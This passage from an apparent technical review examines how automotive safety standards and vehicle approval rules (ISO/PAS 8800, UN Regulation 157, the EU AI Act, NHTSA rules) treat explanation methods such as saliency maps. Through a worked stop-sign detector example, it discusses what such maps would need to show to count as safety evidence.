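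Engineers who want a pass mark have to derive one themselves. They choose the properties that matter for their system, select methods that address them, and set acceptance criteria, which may include thresholds. These criteria become part of an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. A manufacturer could therefore require a maximum deletion area for its saliency maps, but TR 5469 would not help it defend the number.

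### ISO/PAS 8800

The specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements for conformity. Its introduction nevertheless states that it is not possible to give detailed process or product requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has many applications with different safety requirements and the state of the art is changing quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for making a separate assurance argument for each project.

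The first reason, the variety of applications, is convincing for a document that covers both pedestrian detectors and engine controllers that use AI to optimise performance. A heat map over a photograph would be meaningless for an engine controller. But only the second reason explains why there are no detailed requirements specific to camera networks. A committee that had chosen a saliency method in 2024 would have had to rely on faithfulness tests that often contradict one another.

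*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) says that Annex D of the document treats explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems. Annex D is informative, so a manufacturer can claim conformity without demonstrating a particular degree of explainability.

At least in ISO's draft of August 2024, Annex G covers saliency maps in subclause G.4.7, "Attention or saliency maps", which is followed by G.4.8, "Interpretable latent features". The page numbers in the table of contents suggest that G.4.7 is no longer than about a page. Annex G is still informative in the published edition.

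The draft places these subclauses in a group called "Training safety measures", together with tuning of training settings, robust learning and data augmentation. This presents saliency maps as a way to improve a network during development rather than as proof that the finished network is safe. Research supports this distinction. Grad-CAM has helped to repair a biased network, but no faithfulness test has established that a saliency map can be trusted as evidence on its own.

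Some of the main clauses could still apply to an explanation tool. One covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. If a manufacturer's assurance argument relies on a program that computes saliency maps, an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that the program works correctly. A coding error that shifted every map by 20 pixels, for example, could make a detector that relies on the stop line appear to rely on the sign. Such evidence would cover only the software, and a correctly programmed method can still be unfaithful to the network.

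### Deriving requirements from the binding clauses

Although the standards name no explanation methods, Priyadershi and colleagues argue that they require more of explanations than this suggests. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which leads to an error that can spread through the system. Its binding clauses on safety analysis require engineers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies involved. Even an accurate ranking of features does not contain such a chain.

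To make this argument testable, the paper derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a guide from the University of York, and judged whether each method's type of output could satisfy each criterion. The strongest alternative to the familiar tools was the structural causal model, a graph whose arrows represent assumed causes and whose equations predict what happens when someone changes a variable.

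| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual examples | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

They considered SHAP suitable for defining safety requirements and for verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only. Causal methods scored at least 50 percentage points higher than the best alternative in hazard identification, data management and incident investigation. Hazard identification, for example, had four criteria worth two points each. The structural causal model received all eight points and the best non-causal method received three, a gap of 62.5 percentage points.

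These scores depend heavily on interpretation. Priyadershi and colleagues read "causal" strictly, as predicting the effect of an intervention, and they acknowledge that this favours certain methods more than other readings would. They did the scoring themselves and have planned but not yet run a check by outside raters. All of them work for NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for automated driving.

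A more basic objection is that the binding clauses apply to the safety analysis as a whole, so no single tool has to produce the entire chain. In the stop-sign example, a saliency map suggests that the stop line matters, and the engineer can measure the line's effect on the score by painting it out. The engineer can then write down the chain from a missing line to a missed sign and a car that drives through the junction. Grad-CAM could have started this analysis even though it fails most of the 19 criteria.

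A method's accuracy also can't be judged from its type of output. Priyadershi and colleagues tested three of the methods on 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as rain and changes in brightness. At its main setting, the structural causal model connected only three of the seven to changes in the planned trajectory, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven. Diagnoses of the cause from the system's later signals were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

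SHAP ranked the active disturbance among the top five features in 52.9% of the cases where the trajectory changed but the model's written reasoning did not. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore accept that a method can fail their criteria and still be useful for screening.

Priyadershi and colleagues therefore make a good case that a heat map alone cannot meet the requirements for safety analysis. They do not show that the standards require causal models, and they note that the standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

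### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's catalogue lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, meaning it is due for revision. The Serbian standards institute's register dates this stage to 10 February 2026 and lists two proposed successors as abandoned. One of them, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), would have been another PAS.

The two replacements are planned as full International Standards, and the same register dates both projects to 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts can refine these requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. A binding rule on saliency maps would fit better in one of those later parts than in Part 2. Publication is probably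 years away, as both projects have only just begun.

DIN, the German standards body, lists two ISO projects that began on 2 June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Both are to produce technical reports, so even if the first recommended a faithfulness metric, manufacturers would not have to use it. BSI, the British standards body, has already published its own example of applying ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025).

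### Other safety standards

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, has a short section on machine learning, Annex D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning" (listed in Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). All its annexes are informative, so the section cannot oblige a manufacturer to use an explanation tool. The binding part of the standard requires engineers to identify functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A saliency map is one possible way to find them, alongside test drives, simulation and the study of accidents.

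ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design and testing of entire automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching framework that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to ISO, Annex B of the specification applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so advice on explaining a driving network would fit there. ISO's draft includes calculating collision rates among its examples of metrics and validation. Collision rates measure a vehicle's behaviour and saliency maps are meant to explain it, so a good result for one cannot replace the other.

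UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework for evidence-based safety arguments, which also cover transparency. A developer could use a saliency map in such an argument if the developer explained why the map supports the claim and addressed the obvious objections. For the stop-sign detector, these would include that the map may be unfaithful or may come from an older version of the network.

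Two further documents concern AI in general. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes explanation methods and the purposes they can serve for different groups of people. It could help a manufacturer choose a method, but it is not a vehicle safety standard and does not specify how faithful a map must be for a given level of risk. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is closer to safety practice because it is meant to turn the subject of TR 5469 into requirements, guidance and examples. Work on the examples began in May 2024, when ISO/IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2024).

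Standards are even less useful for the newest driving systems. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, repeat the assessment that developers of end-to-end systems can hardly rely on standards alone, because validated standards for this technology are lacking. Such a system may have no separate stop-sign detector whose score an engineer could explain, so a rule written for detectors would not directly apply.

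### United Nations regulations

Unlike informative guidance, approval rules are binding on manufacturers. They mostly concern how the vehicle behaves, how the manufacturer manages safety and what the vehicle records.

| Rules | Main evidence of safety | Records and reports | Explanation of a network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Tests, audit of the safety concept | Time-stamped events during automated driving | Not required |
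| UN rules for automated driving (2026) | Safety case, safety management, tests | Monitoring in service | Not among the main elements of the drafts |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Scenarios, tests, audits | Event data, reports from service | Not required |
| United States | Manufacturer's own certification, objective tests | Crash reports | Not required |

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for a system that drives while the human does something else. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. Its original version of 2020 contains a precise rule for a slower car that cuts in front. The system has to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision satisfies

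$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Any technical service can measure these quantities on a test track, whatever software is in the car. An equally precise rule for saliency maps would need an agreed quantity to measure, and the tests of faithfulness do not agree on one.

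Regulation 157 also requires a recorder for events such as system activation and deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list. The list includes braking by the driver, but has no entry for the network mistaking a shadow for a vehicle.

The recorder also does not have to store what a later explanation would need. TR 5469 mentions that explainable AI can help investigate an incident if the input data, which may be short-lived, have been recorded. To compute a saliency map for a fatal decision, an investigator needs the camera frame and the exact weights that were in the car, and a list of events contains neither.

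An explanation could still reach the authority in one way, through the audit of the manufacturer's safety concept that the regulation requires. The audit includes documents about how the system works and how it handles hazards. If the manufacturer used saliency maps in its analysis, an auditor could ask to see them. The manufacturer could also pass the audit with other evidence.

Drafts of the June 2026 UN rules for fully automated driving relied mainly on safety management and the safety case. Under the rules, whether a detector's behavior needs to be explained depends on what the manufacturer claims. If the manufacturer claims in the safety case that the detector responds to signs and not to their surroundings, the authority can ask for evidence, which might include a saliency map. Test results may be enough if the manufacturer claims only that the detector misses fewer than a given share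 of signs within the operational design domain.

### The European Union and the AI Act

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers must cover relevant traffic scenarios, pass tests, submit their safety concept and safety management to an audit, and report on vehicles in service. If they use simulation, they must also show that it is credible. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for acceptable risk, but has no corresponding figure for the quality of an explanation.

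The requirement for credible simulation is a precedent for explanation tools because it applies to a tool that produces evidence rather than to the vehicle. A simulator that models every road as dry could hide a fault, as could an unfaithful saliency map. But engineers can compare a simulated braking distance with a measured one, and they have no direct measurement of which pixels a trained network used.

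The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses explanation but does not fill the gap. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk, and the act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output. The instructions for such a system must also describe, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight.

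For road vehicles, however, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 does not impose these duties directly. It places the vehicle approval regulations in a group of laws to which most of its requirements do not apply. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new rules under the vehicle regulations. A future amendment of Regulation 2022/1426 could therefore require carmakers to provide explanations, but the AI Act does not itself require them to.

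Even a direct duty of transparency might not require a faithful saliency map. A message such as "stopping for a pedestrian" could help a person interpret the car's behaviour without showing what the network had responded to. The act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions wouldn't help an accident investigator either, because it covers decisions about people in listed areas such as employment and credit, not a car's braking decisions.

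### The United States

A US federal vehicle safety standard must use objective terms, so it could not include a vague requirement for explanations, such as that a saliency map be "convincing". NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking is typical. It specifies speeds and test conditions under which a car must stop without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy in front of it. Compliance doesn't depend on whether the car uses a neural network or on how that network recognises the dummy.

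An objective rule for saliency maps could still pass an unfaithful method and fail a faithful one. For example, regulators could require the brightest point to lie on the stop sign in 95% of a fixed set of images. This test, known as the pointing game, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Since 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The reports must cover facts such as time, place, speed and damage, but they don't have to include an analysis of the network. NHTSA can demand further documents when it investigates a possible defect. If a company's engineers computed saliency maps and ignored a warning in them, those maps could become evidence, even though no rule required the engineers to create them.

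### A comparison with aviation

Aviation regulators have given explanations a more definite role. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works together with them. It distinguishes the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that a pilot or air traffic controller needs during operation, and sets objectives for both. EASA expects applicants to identify who needs an explanation and to choose suitable methods themselves. This guidance is not binding law either, but it makes explainability something applicants have to address rather than one of several optional measures. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. Vehicle regulators could adopt the distinction between the two groups without deciding which saliency method is best. A driver who wants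 to know why the car is slowing down needs an answer within seconds, while an engineer checking whether the network depends on stop lines can take weeks and run experiments.

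## What an explanation would have to show to count as safety evidence

Neither the standards nor the approval rules prescribe an explanation method, so a manufacturer that wants to use one has to fit it into its own safety argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through such an argument for a network that detects stop signs. The written argument doesn't mention saliency maps or any other explanation method, so it is useful for testing what one would add.

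### A worked argument for stop signs

The argument starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From the frame rate, the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking, they then work out how reliably the network has to detect a sign and at what distance. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The network detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
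- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement still allows many errors. As with a runtime monitor, an error rate of 1% per frame means more than 1,000 mistakes an hour, so a later component has to compare several frames before the car brakes.

Hawkins translates all three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses signs, makes false detections or places boxes badly. The network has to reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction and damage.

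| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Derivation from permitted misses, frame rate and braking distance |
| Data | About 52,000 images from German roads, without signs that the UK does not use; trained labellers and spot checks; synthetic rain, fog and glare |
| Choice of network | Many trained candidates compared on internal test data, with a log of the reasons |
| Verification | Separate images, prepared by people outside the development team, with difficult combinations such as fog and low light |
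| Robustness | Tests and formal verification showing that the chosen network stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

All of this evidence concerns the data, the development process or the network's outward behaviour. Hawkins does not claim to cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the omission of explanation tools does not mean they were rejected. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) also omits them from its example, a component that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain. Among other requirements, the component must make at most one false classification in ten hours and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if confidence drops below 0.80. Engineers can measure both without knowing why the network decided as it did.

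Certification under ISO/PAS 8800 has also begun. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate, which covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. This kind of certificate does not assess what a particular network has learned.

### A fault that meets the requirement

Suppose the detector in the running example relies on the stop line. In the test images, 4% of the signs have no line, and the detector misses all of them but finds 99% of the others. Its overall detection rate is 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95%, so it meets the first requirement. But a car approaching one of the signs without a line at 50 km/h is within 80 metres of it for 5.8 seconds, and the detector misses the sign in all of the roughly 170 frames. Comparing several frames doesn't help, because the detector makes the same error in each one.

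Hawkins requires images for every viable combination of the listed conditions, which means up to 1,728 combinations with about 30 images for each. But road markings are not among the conditions, so a dataset could meet this requirement even if every image contained a stop line. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and a real project would use a longer one, but it would cover stop lines only if someone thought to add them.

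Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, consider mean average precision unsuitable for assessing safety because a network can score well on it and still make systematic errors. They prefer absolute numbers of missed and false detections. In the example, these numbers would help only if engineers counted signs without lines separately.

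One requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this gap. According to Hawkins, verification has to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on a stop line is an unintended property, so a saliency map would be relevant to this requirement.

### Adding a saliency map

A map does not support the claim by itself. The argument also needs several assumptions, each with its own evidence.

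| Step | Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Within the operational design domain, the stop-sign score does not depend on road markings | All the steps below |
| Observation | None of 1,000 saliency maps highlights a road marking | The maps, their settings and the exact version of the network |
| Faithfulness | If a marking changed the score by 0.05 or more, the map would highlight it | Trials with detectors whose dependence on a marking is known |
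| Sampling | The images represent the operational design domain | A record of how engineers chose them |
| Reading | A reviewer would notice a highlighted marking | Trials with reviewers |
| Software | The program computes the method correctly | Tool qualification |

The faithfulness step is the hardest. General faithfulness tests do not establish it, because they often contradict one another and do not measure what this step requires. A manufacturer could instead train 20 copies of the detector on images with a planted road marking, then paint out the marking to confirm that each copy depends on it. If the maps revealed the dependence in 18 copies, the estimated detection rate for this kind of fault would be 90%. The manufacturer would also have to count how often the maps highlight the marking for detectors that ignore it, and argue that real, unknown faults resemble the planted ones.

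Engineers could also paint out the stop lines in the test images and run the real detector again. This tests the claim directly, and the map then adds little. The map would be most valuable for features that nobody suspects, but nobody can run the experiment that would confirm what the map shows about those features. A manufacturer could reasonably claim, at most, that it searched for unsuspected features with a method that found a known share of planted ones.

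### How much 1,000 maps can show

Each map explains one frame, so a claim about the whole operational design domain depends on sampling. If the detector relies on a wrong feature in a share $p$ of all images, the probability that $n$ independent images contain no such case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

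For 1,000 maps without a fault, the limit is 0.30%. The formula assumes that the review catches every fault. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.60%, and if nobody knows what share it catches, the formula gives no limit.

It also assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 frames last 33 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h could record the last 80 metres of its approach to about six stop signs. If a fault affects either all the frames of an approach or none, the sample contains only about six independent observations.

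| Independent observations without a fault | Upper limit on the share with a fault |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Engineers should therefore take one frame from each of 1,000 different junctions rather than 1,000 frames from one drive. But if only 1% of the junctions have snow, the sample contains ten snowy ones, and the limit for snow is 26%. Lowering the overall limit to 0.003% would take 100,000 junctions. Computing the maps on a single processor would take 81 days at 70 seconds each, the time D-RISE needed for one detector. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take one reviewer about 14 working weeks.

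Kurzidem and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems make the same assumption about independence. They applied the development cycle of ISO/PAS 8800 to a factory where cameras must stop a robot arm when a person comes near. Their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in a deliberately difficult test set, or about 25%. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would reduce the probability of a miss to $0.2518^9$, or about 0.000004, below their limit of 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour.

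Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the errors are independent, but their examples suggest that the errors are not. The detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with a person hidden behind a box, and either situation can easily last longer than nine frames. The calculation also compares a probability per group of frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine frames, so with a person always in view there would be about one miss every 20 hours even if the errors were independent.

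They found these weaknesses without an explanation method, partly by looking at the frames in which the detector had failed. They responded by using several camera angles and a conventional motion detector as a backup. A manufacturer should probably do the same kind of error analysis before it computes any saliency maps, because the analysis takes little effort and starts from real failures. It can't reveal a fault that has not yet caused an error in the test images, but a saliency map might help find one.

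### Pass marks and settings

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case of an AI component. A manufacturer that used saliency maps as a test would need such a criterion, for example that at most 10% of the attribution may lie outside the sign.

The 10% limit would be hard to justify. The 95% in Hawkins's first requirement comes from the number of signs a car may miss, but nothing connects 10% of the attribution with a number of missed signs. Suppose the detector reports a sign when the score is at least 0.90. One image scores 0.96, and 8% of that, or 0.077, comes from the stop line, so the map passes. Without the line, the score would be about 0.88, and the car would miss the sign. Another detector might get 15% of its score from the metal post, which nearly every sign has, and fail the test even though it is safer.

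A manufacturer could train many detectors and test whether those with more attribution outside the sign miss more signs when the surroundings change. Any limit on outside attribution based on the results would apply only to that type of detector, attribution method and dataset.

Attributions also depend on the method's settings. A different baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution, and a different rule for layer-wise relevance propagation can remove it. If a misleading map has a 10% chance of passing under each setting, and an engineer tries five settings with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Engineers should therefore fix the method, the baseline and the score to be explained before they see the verification images. Hawkins takes a similar precaution with the images by having people outside the development team prepare them.

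### Qualifying the explanation software

Part 8 of ISO 26262 describes how to establish confidence in software tools. An engineer first classifies the tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction cannot introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and as TI2 otherwise. The engineer then rates their confidence that the development process would prevent or catch the malfunction. This rating, called tool error detection, is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. The impact and detection ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

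| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the two higher levels, the manufacturer can cite experience from earlier use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool, or use one developed to a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

The rating depends on how engineers use the tool. If saliency maps only suggest extra experiments and never replace a planned test, there is a case for TI1, because a broken program would make the team miss some ideas but would not remove a safeguard. If engineers use the maps as evidence that the detector ignores road markings, the rating is TI2, because a broken program could hide a fault.

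The completeness check for Integrated Gradients is not enough to catch such a malfunction. A programming error that turned the map upside down would move the stop line's attribution into the sky but leave the sum of the attributions unchanged. A better check is to run the software on a small artificial network that reads only one corner of the image, so that the correct map is known. Running this check after every software update could justify TD1 or TD2. Relying on reviewers to notice strange maps would be closer to TD3, because a wrong map can look plausible.

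Engineers validate a tool by comparing it with its specification, and for a saliency program the specification is the attribution method. A correct implementation of an unfaithful method would therefore pass validation, much as a vehicle with a functional insufficiency can work as designed.

### Uses that require less proof

A map needs much less support if it leads to an experiment instead of serving as evidence, because if the map is wrong, the team has only wasted an experiment. Suppose a map highlights the stop line during development. The engineer adds "stop line present or absent" to Hawkins's list of conditions, which doubles the possible combinations to 3,456. The data then have to include signs without lines, and the detector has to reach 0.90 on them. A detector that misses every such sign would fail. The safety case would contain this test result and would not need the map.

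Engineers can also use maps to choose test data. They can sort thousands of images by how much of the attribution lies outside the sign, look at the extreme cases and collect more scenes like them. The main danger in both uses is that a team may see only normal-looking maps and stop searching too early.

Accident investigation is another suitable use. *2.8 Explainability*, guidance by Omeiza and Kunze published by the University of York, lists accident investigators, auditors and insurers among those who need explanations. It cites a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to question an automated system after an incident, and that the vehicle store key data from before, during and after it. An investigator with the recorded frames and the network's weights can spend days on a single event. A saliency map can suggest which parts of a frame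 to cover or remove first, and the change in the network's output then provides the evidence.

Omeiza and Kunze also observe that driving research has mostly evaluated explanations through user studies, which measure qualities such as trust and understanding rather than the faithfulness that investigators need.

Interviews with 15 experts on AI, explainable AI and certification, published in 2024, led to a similar conclusion. Explanation methods can help developers find biases and failures in a model, but their effect on certification is likely to be limited because certification depends on comprehensive and correct information about a system. The interviews record professional opinion and do not test the methods, but the reasoning agrees with the experimental evidence on unfaithful and incomplete maps.

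The European research project SAFEXPLAIN, which began in October 2022, has tried to make AI compatible with safety standards in cars, trains and spacecraft. HiPEAC's announcement of a project webinar, *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, cites as motivation the lack of systematic ways to build explanation methods into the development of safety-critical AI. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) responds with an annex to conventional safety management that adds the steps needed for AI.

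Much of the project's technical work concerns whether the system should trust a prediction. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's own account of its first 18 months, its checks address three situations:

- The input differs from the training data.
- The input is familiar, but the model cannot make a reliable prediction.
- The input contains too little information, for example because objects overlap.

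SAFEXPLAIN (2025) later released a software library that includes detectors for unusual inputs, outputs and activations. These detectors are closer to runtime monitors than to saliency maps. The account of the first 18 months reports that "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively, but it gives no error rates for the checks. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a demonstrator intended to support assisted braking, with complete demonstrators and test suites planned for September 2025.

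### Interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

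Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She argues more generally that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples from training. These networks identified bird species nearly as well as ordinary networks.

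A fair objection to Rudin's first argument is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model. An engineer who wants to know whether the stop line matters needs a correct answer only to that question. But this objection supports targeted experiments more than saliency maps, which are not guaranteed to answer any particular question correctly.

Her argument about accuracy is also stronger for tables than for camera images. A person can interpret age and previous offences but not a single pixel, and nobody has written a short list of rules that finds stop signs in raw pixels. Networks that compare image parts do not fully solve this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that barely visible changes, such as those from image compression, could strongly affect the similarity such a network computed between two parts. Concept bottleneck models have a related weakness,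 because a value named "octagon" can also carry information about the stop line.

Interpretability may also conflict with safety. Suppose an opaque detector misses 20 of 10,000 signs and an interpretable one misses 30. Choosing the interpretable detector means accepting ten more misses in exchange for understanding its errors better. This could be worthwhile if that understanding helped engineers fix more than ten of the errors, or if the opaque detector's 20 misses were all at one type of junction that the test set under-represented. Rudin's position is most convincing where the interpretable model is just as accurate, which a manufacturer can establish only by building and testing both.

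A car can use interpretable models for some components and opaque models for others. In Hawkins's design, the network outputs boxes and labels, and separate components track the objects and decide what the car should do. Those later components work with named quantities such as position and sign type, so interpretable models are much more practical there. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose the SafeX framework, which allows such combinations. Monitors check opaque modules, such as a pedestrian detector, and if they detect unexpected behaviour, another part of the system can serve as a fallback. The unit that controls the vehicle can be interpretable. An end-to-end network has no such boundary between perception and decision, so its developers would have to change the architecture before they could follow Rudin's advice even in part.
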